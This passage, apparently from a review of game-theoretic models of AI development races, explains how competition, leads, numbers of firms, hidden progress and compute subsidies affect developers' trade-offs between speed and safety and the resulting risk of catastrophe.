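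Polborn illustrates π with Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project. When Compton first heard that a bomb might make the ocean explode, he thought it better to lose the war than to take any chance of ending humanity, which corresponds to π = 0. He later decided he could accept a risk of up to about three in a million, so his π was small but positive.

### Why everyone ends up at the same level

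Suppose two players choose 4 and 6, with α = 3. The more careful player can move up to 6 without adding to the risk, because its rival is already there, and this raises its chance of winning from 23 to 50 percent. Any player below the highest level can gain in the same way, so in equilibrium all players choose the same level. This holds as long as each player places some value on winning, however small.

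A player that goes above the current highest level adds to the risk, so it has to weigh that against a better chance of winning. The added risk is the same whoever takes the step, but the prize matters most to the player with the highest π. If that player doesn't want to go further, nobody else does either, so its preferences determine which levels can last.

For example, suppose there are two players, α is 3 and the risk rises in proportion to looseness. If both have π = 0.02, they can keep the risk as low as 1.5 percent. If one of them has π = 0.1 instead, they can keep it only as low as 6.7 percent, and the other player accepts that risk. Making the less eager player less eager still would not lower it. An agreement to share the prize would therefore reduce the risk only if the most eager player joined it.

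The exact match among all players depends on the assumption that extra looseness requires no sacrifice. Polborn also considers a version in which players must sacrifice something to gain strength, and those that value winning much less than the others may then stay below the top level.

### The equilibrium condition

A common level of looseness can last only if

(N − 1)/N² × απ/(1 + π/N) ≤ ε.

Here N is the number of players, π is the highest value any player places on winning, and ε is the percentage by which the chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls when looseness rises by 1 percent. For example, if a 1 percent rise in looseness lowers that chance from 0.6 to 0.588, a fall of 2 percent, then ε is 2.

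With two players and α = 3, a player that becomes 1 percent looser raises its chance of winning by 0.75 percentage points. At π = 0.1, this increase is worth 0.00075. In a catastrophe, the player would lose 1, plus 0.05 for its even chance of the prize. The player therefore gains by loosening unless doing so cuts the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by at least 0.00075/1.05, or about 0.071 percent. If risk is proportional to looseness, the cut is this large only when the risk has reached 6.7 percent.

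At α = 30, the lowest lasting risk is 42 percent, even though the players still consider a catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good. Polborn shows that if α is high enough, the only equilibrium is one in which nobody shows any restraint, no matter how small the prize is.

### Why two players can be worse than many

A lone developer would take no risk, because it would win anyway. Danger appears when a second developer enters, but according to Polborn, further entrants reduce it if π is at most 1. With many rivals, a small increase in strength is less likely to decide who wins, while the harm each player suffers in a catastrophe hardly shrinks, because "dead is dead" no matter how many others die. With ordinary pollution, by contrast, each polluter bears a smaller share of the harm as the number of polluters grows.

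However, the condition above covers only small changes in looseness. With ten players, π = 0.1 and α = 3, it gives a lowest risk of 2.6 percent. A player that doubled its looseness would double this risk but raise its chance of winning from 10 to 47 percent. The extra chance is worth about 3.7 points, more than the 2.6 points of added risk, so the 2.6 percent level is not stable. The table compares the condition with unpublished calculations from the same model that allow changes of any size.

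| Players | α = 3, small steps | α = 3, any step | α = 30, small steps | α = 30, any step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 42% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 39% | 40% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 32% | 38% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 21% | 34% |

Two players are still the worst case, but adding players helps less than the condition suggests, because it helps only if the new players are no more eager to win than the existing ones. If a third player with π = 0.2 joined two players with π = 0.1 at α = 3, the lowest lasting risk would rise from 6.7 to 11 percent.

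A later model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, gives the opposite result. In it, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety, and the risk rises. Whether two developers are more dangerous than ten therefore depends on what they give up to be safe, so the 2025 result is weak support for encouraging new entrants.

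### When one player is stronger than the other

The players in Polborn's model differ in how much they value winning but not in capability. Two players with the same looseness always have the same chance of winning, so the model doesn't determine whether the most reckless player is a leader or a laggard.

The following extension is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose that two players with equal looseness have chances q and 1 − q of winning, and that the prize is worth 1 to both. If either becomes 1 percent looser, its chance of winning rises by αq(1 − q) percentage points, which is the same for both. But a player with a chance q of winning loses 1 + q in a catastrophe, so its temptation to loosen is proportional to

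q(1 − q)/(1 + q).

For the laggard, q is its own chance, which is lower than the leader's. The last two columns of the table show the lowest risk at which each player would stop loosening, assuming α = 3 and risk proportional to looseness.

| Chances of winning | Leader's temptation | Laggard's temptation | Leader would stop at | Laggard would stop at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 33% | 33% |
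| 80–20 | 0.089 | 0.133 | 21% | 29% |
| 90–10 | 0.047 | 0.082 | 12% | 21% |

A wider lead reduces the pressure on both players to take risks, but the laggard sets the level of risk for both. At an 80–20 split, the leader would stop at a 21 percent risk. The laggard expects only a fifth of the prize, so it has less to lose and keeps taking more risk until the level reaches 29 percent. The leader then matches it, because being more cautious than the laggard would reduce its chance of winning without making anyone safer. The leader would set the level instead only if it valued winning more than 2.5 times as much as the laggard does.

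A prize worth 1 is an extreme case, though. A player that values winning this much would be indifferent between losing safely and a coin toss between victory and catastrophe, a gamble that Polborn thinks almost everyone would refuse. With a prize of π = 0.1 and an 80–20 split, the leader would stop at a risk of 4.3 percent and the laggard at 4.7 percent. The laggard still sets the limit, but that limit is only slightly higher than the leader's.

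### Three ways a laggard could erode a leader's norms

A leader may lower its safety standards, as in Polborn's model, because it would otherwise lose ground to a less careful rival. Some companies' safety policies refer to what rivals do, and a later section covers these. Another section covers experiments on how rivals affect safety choices. In one of them, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe choices depended partly on how the opponent had played.

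Norms can also erode through imitation. In the evolutionary model of Han and colleagues, developers tend to copy whoever earns more, so a leader is unlikely to copy a laggard unless the laggard overtakes it in earnings. With β = 0.1 in their formula, a leader earning 80 a month would copy a laggard earning 20 only about 0.2 percent of the time. If recklessness had raised the laggard's earnings to 100, the leader would copy it 88 percent of the time.

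Imitation may be more dangerous in practice than in the model, where average earnings already take disasters into account. Real managers see only what has happened so far. A developer that runs a 5 percent risk of disaster each year has an 86 percent chance of avoiding one for three years, and in that time its methods may look profitable and safe.

The last way is by argument. A leader's staff might conclude that restraint is pointless because a rival has already created the danger. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes a common version of this argument, "if we don't build it, then they will". Wioletta Dziuda uses similar reasoning to explain why firms in her model with Bueno de Mesquita and Polborn may race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. She told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether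 or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win.

Polborn's model supports the competitive response and contains no imitation. It uses the argument that restraint is pointless as a premise, but that alone doesn't make a player loosen its precautions. A player with π = 0 can't reduce the risk by being careful either, but it has no reason to loosen them because it doesn't want the prize. Real precautions cost money, however, so a developer convinced they were pointless might drop them to save the expense.

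People may also use the premise to justify more than it supports. In this model, a leader adds no risk by matching a reckless rival, but it does add risk by being more reckless than that rival. The size of the catastrophe therefore still matters, unlike in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. If a catastrophe were ten times as bad relative to winning, π would fall from 0.1 to 0.01, and the lowest lasting risk for two players at α = 3 would fall from 6.7 to 0.7 percent.

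Restraint can be worthwhile if it changes what rivals do. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm that can credibly commit to moving more cautiously leads its competitors to slow down too. In Polborn's main model, the players choose at the same time, so none can influence the others this way.

### Limits to the laggard's influence

A lagging developer's carelessness matters less if only the strongest system is dangerous, as in the 2013 model. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh similarly assume that the most advanced technology determines the current risk. Polborn's players are equally capable, so the least restrained system is always the strongest, and he doesn't have to choose which of the two determines the risk.

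When capabilities are unequal, the loosest developer may not build the strongest system. Suppose a system's strength is capability times looseness, looseness can't exceed 1, and the risk depends on the strongest system. If the leader has a capability of 10 and the laggard has 6, a laggard with no restraint builds a system of strength 6, which the leader matches at a looseness of 0.6. The leader can't reduce the risk by going below 0.6, but it is responsible for all the risk it adds above that level. If the laggard's capability were only 2, the leader could keep reducing the risk until its looseness reached 0.2.

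A laggard may also be too weak to cause the disaster. If causing it requires a capability of at least 7, the laggard with a capability of 6 can't, and the leader controls the whole risk until the laggard reaches 7. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that AI development may be subject to the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome. The curse applies only to actors capable of building a dangerous system.

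Players may be able to coordinate on the safest equilibrium even when any of them can cause the disaster. With two players, π = 0.1, and α = 3, every level of risk from 6.7 percent to the maximum is an equilibrium. The maximum is always an equilibrium because a player that becomes careful alone falls behind without making anyone safer.

The group's safety is what Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, calls a weakest-link good, meaning that the smallest individual contribution determines how much everyone gets. Polborn cites Hirshleifer's argument that players in such games will naturally settle on the best equilibrium, and adds that if they choose in turn, it is the only equilibrium that remains. The first player can choose the lowest level of recklessness that can last, and the next player, seeing this, has no reason to exceed it.

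In laboratory experiments with weakest-link games, large groups often fail to reach the best equilibrium, and coordination tends to get harder as groups grow. More players may therefore make a lower risk possible in theory but harder to reach in practice.

Coordination also requires some trust. Fudenberg and Koh find that two firms will stop developing a dangerous technology if each sees immediately when the other stops. But if news of a stop arrives late, and each firm suspects strongly enough that its rival would never stop, every equilibrium is a race that continues until disaster. In one of their illustrations, where continuing is very dangerous, this happens when each firm sees less than about a 9 percent chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. Between 9 and 17 percent, stopping at once and racing until disaster are both equilibria. Faster news doesn't always help, because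 each firm then loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped first.

*Against Racing to AGI* argues that racing is in nobody's self-interest, because international cooperation offers most of the same benefits at much lower risk. But in Polborn's model, coordination alone can't bring the level below the lowest that the most tempted player will accept. To go lower, the players have to change what that player gains by loosening. If that player is the laggard, the pact in *The IAEA Solution* targets the right one, since it rewards the laggard for holding back.

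## A model in which the leader pauses while the follower catches up

The players in Polborn's model choose their level of recklessness once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any moment and see each other's progress. The leader may then stop and let the follower catch up, because it expects the follower to slow down once they are level. The leader is less willing to wait when its lead is wide than when it is narrow, which reverses the main result of the 2013 model.

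### Speed, safety and shared risk

Each firm develops at a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), so one unit of capability is a year of progress at full speed. The safety threshold is the highest capability that society can handle safely. It rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, as safety research and institutions improve. At g = 0.5, two years of safety progress make one more year of full-speed development safe.

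There is no danger while the leader is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits. The hazard, or rate of disaster, depends only on how far the leader is above the threshold. If the leader pauses, its existing system remains dangerous until the threshold catches up.

A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's rises. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r. Development costs nothing, so a firm's only reason to slow down is to protect its profits from a disaster.

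The examples below use the invented values α = 0.5, β = 0.3, r = 0.3 and g = 0.5. A year of full-speed progress by one firm raises its profit by 65 percent and cuts its rival's by 26 percent. If both make that progress, each earns 22 percent more.

### The pacing strategy

In what Fudenberg and Koh call the pacing strategy, a firm's speed depends on its position:

- The follower always races.
- The leader races until it reaches the threshold, or a chosen distance above it. It then holds back until the follower draws level. If it stopped above the threshold, it pauses completely until either the threshold or the follower catches up. On the threshold, it advances at speed g.
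- Once the firms are level, they both pause if they are above the threshold. When the threshold catches up, they both advance at speed g.

The follower adds no risk by racing while it is behind, because the hazard depends only on the leader's capability. If the leader is at 2.0, the danger is the same whether the follower is at 1.5 or 1.9. Once they are level, a further step by either firm raises the highest capability and can endanger both.

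Pacing also requires that safety isn't already too far behind. In the example, the hazard is 15 percent a year at any distance above the threshold. Two equally capable firms then pause only if the threshold will catch up within about a year. Otherwise they race forever, because waiting would mean a long period of danger without any growth.

### When pacing is worth more than racing

Suppose both firms are on the threshold. If they advance at speed g forever, each firm's future profits are worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), or 5 years of its current profit. If they race at a constant hazard λ, the figure is 1/(r − (α − β) + λ), or 4 years at λ = 0.15. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

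λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra growth in profit that both firms get by racing instead of pacing. In the example it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the hazard must be at least 10 percent a year.

If the hazard rises with distance, λ is the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable. For example, a hazard that starts at zero and rises by 5 percentage points with each year of racing has an effective hazard of about 15 percent.

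Fudenberg and Koh find three regions:

| Effective hazard in the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| **Below 10%** | Both firms always race |
| **10% to 25%** | Either racing or the pacing strategy |
| **Above 25%** | The pacing strategy, but not permanent racing |

The upper boundary is (1 − g)α. Above it, a leader on the threshold gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because the added safety is worth more than the lost growth.

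Between the boundaries, the leader's choice depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. Suppose the hazard is 15 percent and the leader is on the threshold with a lead of 0.5, which the follower can close in a year. Waiting is worth 4.4 years of current profit to the leader if the follower then slows down, but only 3.7 if it keeps racing. Racing immediately is worth 4.0, so the leader would wait only for a rival it expects to slow down.

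Faster safety progress lowers both boundaries because firms lose less growth by pacing. At g = 0.8, the boundaries fall to 4 and 10 percent. A higher hazard also favours pacing. Patience favours pacing only if the hazard rises with distance, because patient firms give more weight to the later, more dangerous part of a race.

Firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either one breaks the arrangement. This works only if each firm does at least as well by pacing as by racing, so a firm that does better by racing can prevent pacing. Fudenberg and Koh also find cases in which firms earn more by taking turns racing above the threshold than by pacing, so the most profitable form of cooperation isn't necessarily the safest.

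### Why a wider lead makes the leader less willing to wait

The following table shows the payoffs that the model's formulas give for a leader on the threshold, assuming that the follower will slow down after catching up. Payoffs are in years of the leader's current profit.

| Lead | Waiting | Racing, 15% hazard | Racing, 30% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
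| 0.5 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 2.5 |

At a 15 percent hazard, the leader waits if its lead is less than about 0.9 and races if its lead is wider. Waiting benefits the leader because the follower eventually slows down too. With a wide lead, this takes longer, and the follower's progress reduces the leader's profits in the meantime. At a 30 percent hazard, the leader waits however wide its lead is, because avoiding the danger is worth more than keeping the lead.

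A leader already above the threshold is less willing to wait. If it is 0.25 above and the hazard is 15 percent, it waits only when its lead is less than about 0.36.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that a wider lead never makes a racing leader stop. If the hazard rises gradually, a leader may go somewhat past the threshold before stopping, because the first steps past it add little danger. In this case too, a wider lead never makes the leader stop sooner.

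The 2013 model gives the opposite result because a lead in that model only helps a developer win, so the leader can use it to take more care over safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lead earns extra profit for as long as it lasts, and a leader that waits gives up that profit. A wide lead is therefore more likely to make a developer careful if the developer mainly wants to finish first than if it earns money by staying ahead.

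### How hidden progress helps a firm that cheats

In an extension of the model, firms can hide their progress. Each sees its rival's new capabilities only when the rival deploys them, after a delay L. Profits and risk also begin at deployment.

A firm that secretly races while its rival advances at speed g builds a lead of L(1 − g), where L is the delay before the rival can respond. With a six-month delay and g = 0.5, the lead equals three months of full-speed progress. The rival can then race too, but both firms have the same top speed, so it can't close the gap unless the first firm slows down.

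In the example with a 15 percent hazard, cheating is worth 4.6 years of profit with a one-year delay and 5.1 years with a two-year delay, while pacing is worth 5. The longest delay at which pacing survives depends on the hazard:

| Hazard | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 11% | 4 months |
| 15% | 22 months |
| 20% | 55 months |
| 25% or more | any delay |

Even a short period of secrecy can therefore undermine pacing if the danger is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing their progress before deployment, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) work inside the company.

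The leader in the pacing model can risk stopping first because it can start again at any time. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, and each firm may prefer to wait until the other has stopped.

Gan considers an extreme form of openness in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and in his model they all slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. Private research or delays in publication would bring back some of the incentive to race.

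### How much of the incentive to race comes from the contest

In 2026, leaders of AI companies called for slower development, and Gan uses a model to estimate the incentives they would have to overcome. He separates two reasons why labs race faster than they would if a rule set the same research effort for all of them. Each lab wants to win the commercial prize and ignores the part of the danger that falls on its rivals.

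In the model's main example, three labs race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If all three followed a common rule, they would take 69 months, and the risk would be about 6 percent.

If arriving early no longer improved a lab's chance of winning the prize, the risk would fall from 75 to 12 percent, closing 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If labs still competed for the prize but each took into account all the danger from its own research, the risk would fall to 33 percent. Removing the contest as well would then close the remaining 39 percent of the gap.

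The order in which the two reasons are removed matters because they reinforce each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it creates will take three times as much risk for the same private gain, such as a better chance of winning the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest's share is 69 percent when it is removed first and 20 percent when it is removed second, an average of 44 percent.

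These figures are illustrations, not measurements of real companies. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half of their computing power into research, and the contest's large role partly reflects that assumption.

The contest also matters so much in Gan's model because each lab chooses one level of research effort for the whole race, so a lab that chooses a higher level than its rivals gets ahead and stays ahead. By contrast, in the basic version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival can respond immediately, so a firm that breaks away from a tie gains almost no lead.

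### Firms that wait to learn from a rival

A firm may also hold back so that its rival takes the risk of releasing first. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that can each release a product now or test it and decide later. A release shows whether the product is safe, and an unsafe product can be withdrawn after one period. The firms' products tend to have the same flaws, so each firm can learn about its own product from the other's release.

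Suppose both products are safe or both are unsafe, with a 30 percent chance that they are unsafe. A safe product earns a total of 1 per period, and an unsafe one costs 4. Private testing finds 70 percent of unsafe products, and a firm that releases a safe product first keeps 60 percent of the market when its rival enters. The payoffs are:

| | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm releases now** | 0.10, 0.10 | −0.08, 0.28 |
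| **Firm waits** | 0.28, −0.08 | 0.04, 0.04 |

Each firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, even though both would earn more if both released now.

A strong first-mover advantage can reverse this. Suppose testing is perfect, the products have a 25 percent chance of being unsafe, and the first firm keeps 90 percent of the market. Each firm then does better by releasing now, but when both do, each earns 0.25 instead of the 0.38 it would get if both waited. Choi and colleagues find that a race to release is more likely when the first-mover advantage is large or the products have similar risks.

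The two firms are equally capable, so the model doesn't show whether a leader or a laggard would wait. It suggests that a laggard might let the leader discover the dangers first, provided it can still win enough customers afterwards. This applies to accidents that a firm can observe and stop, but not to a catastrophe that would destroy both firms. Society may also be better off if both firms wait when a disaster would do enough harm to others, even if the firms would earn more by releasing early.

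### What happens when the main assumptions change

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threshold would never catch up with a paused leader if safety didn't improve by itself. In Gan's model, the labs produce safety knowledge themselves. He finds that if their safety research achieved nothing, even a common rule wouldn't slow them down, because a slower race would only prolong the danger.

Faster safety progress encourages pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model because firms can grow faster without danger. In Gan's model, it makes racing labs less willing to accept delay, because each month of delay then prevents slightly less harm. Making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the risk from 75 to 63 percent if the labs didn't change their behaviour. But they respond by putting 61 percent of their computing power into research instead of 50, and the risk falls only to 66 percent.

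A leader's pause may also achieve less when there are more than two firms. When one of the three labs in Gan's model slows to the level of the common rule, its rivals cut the share of computing power they use for research only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, and this drop is about a quarter of what the common rule would achieve. The two rivals still compete with each other, and each can cause a catastrophe.

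If the follower can itself cause a disaster, the effect depends on how the risks combine. As an illustration that isn't in the paper, suppose the follower takes fewer precautions than the leader and creates a 15 percent hazard until it catches up, after which both firms pace safely. For a leader on the threshold with a lead of 0.5, waiting is then worth 3.8 years of profit instead of 4.4.

If only the more dangerous firm determines the risk, as in Polborn's model, racing is still worth 4.0 and the leader races, because waiting would no longer reduce the danger while the follower caught up. If the two firms' risks add up instead, the hazard in a race is 30 percent and racing is worth only 2.5, so the leader still waits. A dangerous follower therefore discourages the leader from waiting only if waiting does little to reduce the total risk.

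## Unequal resources: what happens when one developer can spend more

Development costs nothing in Fudenberg and Koh's main model, so a rich firm has no advantage over a poor one. Real developers have to pay for computing power, or compute, and some can afford far more of it than others. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) study developers that buy compute and divide it between making their systems stronger and making them safer. They find that a very large advantage for one developer makes everyone safer, but a modest one can make the race more dangerous.

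### How developers divide their spending

Each developer buys compute at a price r and chooses how much to use for performance (X_p) and how much for safety (X_s). These amounts determine its performance p and safety s:

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α / p^θ

B is how productive the developer is at improving performance, and A is how productive it is at safety research. The exponents α and β measure how much the output of each kind of work grows with more compute. With an exponent of 0.5, a developer needs four times the compute to get twice the result.

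Here s is the odds against a disaster, so it can be greater than 1. At s = 9, the developer has a 90 percent chance of not causing one.

The exponent θ measures how much harder it is to make a stronger system safe. At θ = 0, performance has no effect on safety. At θ = 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding a disaster unless the developer does more safety work. The exponent can also be negative if only safe products perform well in the market, as may be true of self-driving cars.

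A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so one with twice its rival's performance wins two thirds of the time. The winner gets 1 and the losers get 0, but if there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every developer loses d. Each developer also pays for its compute. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, and in another version only the winner can.

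Jensen and colleagues couldn't solve these equations by hand, so they used a computer to find the Nash equilibrium. The program starts with a guess about what each developer spends. It then calculates each developer's best response to the others' previous choices and repeats this step until the choices stop changing.

The process isn't guaranteed to settle, although Jensen and colleagues report that it works well in practice. They checked each claim at many combinations of parameters, so the claims are patterns in the results, not mathematical proofs.

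When developers are identical, cheaper compute improves safety only if θ is below α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and each developer quadruples its compute for both safety and performance. Performance doubles, and the odds of avoiding a disaster double at θ = 0, stay the same at θ = 1 and halve at θ = 2. Making compute more expensive for everyone reduces the risk if safety gets harder quickly enough as systems improve that θ is above α/β.

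### Helping the stronger or the weaker developer

A government or cloud provider might subsidize compute for only one developer. Jensen and colleagues give an example in which one developer is twice as productive as the other (B is twice as high) and whichever developer gets the subsidy pays half price.

When θ is low and either developer can cause a disaster, subsidising the weaker developer is safer than subsidising the stronger one. When θ is fairly high, subsidising the stronger developer is the safest option. When θ is very high, subsidising nobody is safest, though subsidising the stronger developer is still safer than subsidising the weaker one.

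The following table gives the equilibrium risks for this example when θ = 1, α = β = 0.5, A = 10, d = 1, the full price is 1, and B is 2 for the stronger developer and 1 for the weaker. These are calculations from the model's equations, not published results.

| Who pays half price | Stronger developer's chance of winning | Risk from stronger developer | Risk from weaker developer | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
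| Nobody | 60% | 10.9% | 8.8% | 18.8% |
| Stronger developer | 67% | 10.1% | 8.7% | 17.9% |
| Weaker developer | 53% | 11.5% | 8.8% | 19.3% |
| Both | 60% | 10.9% | 8.8% | 18.8% |

Helping the weaker developer makes the race closer, and the stronger one responds by taking less care. Helping the stronger developer relieves some of this competitive pressure. But the effects are small, and the best and worst choices differ by only 1.4 percentage points.

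At θ = 0, where neither developer has to give up safety to improve its performance, the same subsidy reduces the total risk from 41.9 percent to 38.4 percent if it goes to the stronger developer and to 37.9 percent if it goes to the weaker. Jensen and colleagues explain that widening the gap would put more pressure on the weaker developer to cut corners. (Risk levels at different values of θ aren't comparable, because θ also changes the model's safety scale.)

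If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the stronger developer is better whenever θ is above −1, which includes every case in which performance makes safety harder. This is probably because the stronger developer usually wins, so its safety matters more.

### Why a modest advantage can be worse than none

Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make the risk of disaster as low as desired, as long as developers care at all about avoiding disaster. The subsidised developer gets so far ahead that its rival can barely compete, and can then use its cheap compute for safety.

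Smaller subsidies can do the opposite. The table below uses the same assumptions as before, except that the two developers are equally productive (B = 1) and θ is 2.

| Price paid by the favoured developer | Its chance of winning | Its own risk | Rival's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full price | 50% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| Half | 57% | 4.2% | 3.8% | 7.8% |
| One tenth | 69% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.9% |
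| One hundredth | 81% | 3.8% | 2.9% | 6.7% |

Even a 90 percent discount leaves the race more dangerous than no discount. The favoured developer uses some of the extra compute to improve performance, and its stronger system is harder to make safe. It also does more safety work, but not enough to make up for the added difficulty. Total risk falls only when the developer's advantage is so large that extra performance would hardly improve its chance of winning.

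In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the research, Jensen says another reason a small advantage can be especially bad is that a laggard only slightly behind may find it worthwhile to give up safety to catch up. That hardly happens in this example. When the favoured developer pays half price, its rival's risk stays at about 3.8 percent, and most of the added danger comes from the favoured developer.

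The model also doesn't let developers enter the race or leave it completely, so a weaker developer can't respond to a rival's large advantage by dropping out. In the patent-race models, a follower may drop out even when it is only slightly behind. If a modest subsidy led the weaker developer to leave, the race could be safer than these results suggest.

### Why helping the more careful developer can backfire

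Whether a subsidy should go to the developer that cares more about safety depends on why that developer is more careful.

If one developer considers a disaster twice as bad as its rival does (d = 2 versus d = 1), with equal productivity and θ = 1, the total risk is 14.7 percent without a subsidy. Halving the price for the more careful developer raises the risk slightly to 14.8 percent, while halving it for the less careful one lowers the risk to 14.2 percent.

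The less careful developer is more sensitive to competition. When its rival gets the subsidy, it cuts corners to keep up, and its own risk rises from 8.6 to 8.8 percent. When it gets the subsidy itself, it has less need to cut corners and its risk falls to about 8.2 percent. The more careful developer takes nearly the same precautions in all three cases.

Jensen and colleagues find the same pattern for many, but not all, combinations of parameters. In one example, the less careful developer is the better choice at every value of θ they plot. When they make safety research ten times as productive and performance research half as productive, the more careful developer becomes the better choice at high values of θ.

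A developer may also be careful because it believes safety is difficult. In another example, the true value of A is 10. One developer knows this, while the other believes A is higher and so underestimates the work needed to avoid a disaster. If only the winner can cause a disaster, it is always better to subsidise the first developer when the second is wrong by a wide enough margin, but subsidising the second can be better when it is only somewhat overconfident. If either developer can cause a disaster, even a large difference in beliefs doesn't determine which one it is better to subsidise.

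These results apply to developers that value safety mainly because a disaster would harm them or make them lose the prize. Jensen and colleagues note that a developer that cared only about safety would behave differently, since it would have no reason to spend a subsidy on performance.

### Splitting the same resources among more firms

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues keep the industry's total resources fixed, whereas a subsidy adds to them. They find that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed and raises the risk.

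Suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed. With two equal firms, one that becomes 10 percent faster raises its chance from 50 to 52.4 percent, a relative gain of about 5 percent. With ten equal firms, its chance rises from 10 to 10.9 percent, a relative gain of about 9 percent. A small firm gains proportionally more from speed because its rivals account for most of the total.

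The next table extends this example, which is much simpler than the published model. The industry has 100 units of resources, and the winner's chance of avoiding a catastrophe equals the share of its own resources it spends on safety.

| Number of firms | Share spent on speed | Safety spending per firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 33 |
| 3 | 40% | 20 |
| 5 | 44% | 11 |
| 10 | 47% | 5 |

The risk of catastrophe in this example equals the share of spending that goes to speed, so it rises from 33 to 47 percent. It would rise faster if it depended on the amount each firm spends on safety, because that amount shrinks much more than the share does. If the ten firms keep their safety research to themselves, each may also pay to make the same discoveries.

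Gan gets a similar result in a model where labs keep their own compute when another joins, instead of dividing a fixed pool. When there are two labs, they put 11 percent of their compute into capability research. This rises to 50 percent with three labs and to the maximum of 95 percent with four. The risk of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four.

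These calculations assume that adding labs doesn't change the industry's total danger for a given research share. If every new lab instead adds its own danger, labs may put less into research as their number grows, because each shares the prize with more rivals. Even then, total risk increased in all of Gan's examples, which covered up to five labs.

### The number of firms at which more resources become dangerous

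In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on how many firms there are. The effect reverses at a critical number of firms. With fewer firms than that, each expects to gain from AGI overall, while with more, each expects to lose but still races.

Suppose winning safely is worth 10 to a firm, every firm loses 10 in a catastrophe, and the winner has an 80 percent chance of avoiding one. If N equal firms race, AGI is worth 8/N − 2 to each on average, because only one can win but all face the danger. This is about 0.7 with three firms, 0 with four and −0.4 with five, so the critical number in this example is four. In the full model, the risk also rises as firms join.

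Five firms would all be better off if nobody built AGI. But AGI is worth 6 to the firm that wins and −2 to each firm that loses, so each still wants to win if it expects its rivals to continue.

When few firms compete, extra resources can reduce the risk, because firms can spend more on safety as well as on speed. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources increase the risk. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that governments might therefore limit the number of competitors and support those that remain.

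The sign may change because more resources bring the outcome closer. A careful firm takes longer to finish, so it cares how much an unfinished race is worth. If the firm expects to gain from AGI, an earlier outcome raises that value, and the firm has less reason to rush to win. If it expects to lose, an earlier outcome lowers that value, and the firm has more reason to try to finish first.

A limit on compute could therefore backfire in an industry with few firms, even though it would slow development. How few depends on the value of winning, how bad a catastrophe would be and how well safety research works, and nobody has reliable figures for these.

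Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues report results about the number of firms and the resources each one has, not the gaps between firms. Their results don't show what would happen if one of five firms had half the industry's compute, or whether a laggard would take more risk than a leader. The Harris School does describe one unusual competitor, a government project that puts safety before speed and encourages private firms to be more cautious. That project differs from its rivals in its aims and needn't be ahead of or behind them.

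### Why money is different from a lead in capability

In the 2013 model, a lead gives a developer room to be careful, but it isn't a resource the developer can allocate. Money can buy safety, speed or both, so its effect depends on how the developer spends it.

Jensen and colleagues' equations can be used to compare an advantage in spending with an advantage in productivity. When two equal developers face the conditions of the first table, with θ = 1, the total risk is 16.7 percent. The risk rises to 18.8 percent if one developer becomes twice as productive at improving performance, but falls to 16.0 percent if that developer instead gets compute at a quarter of the price.

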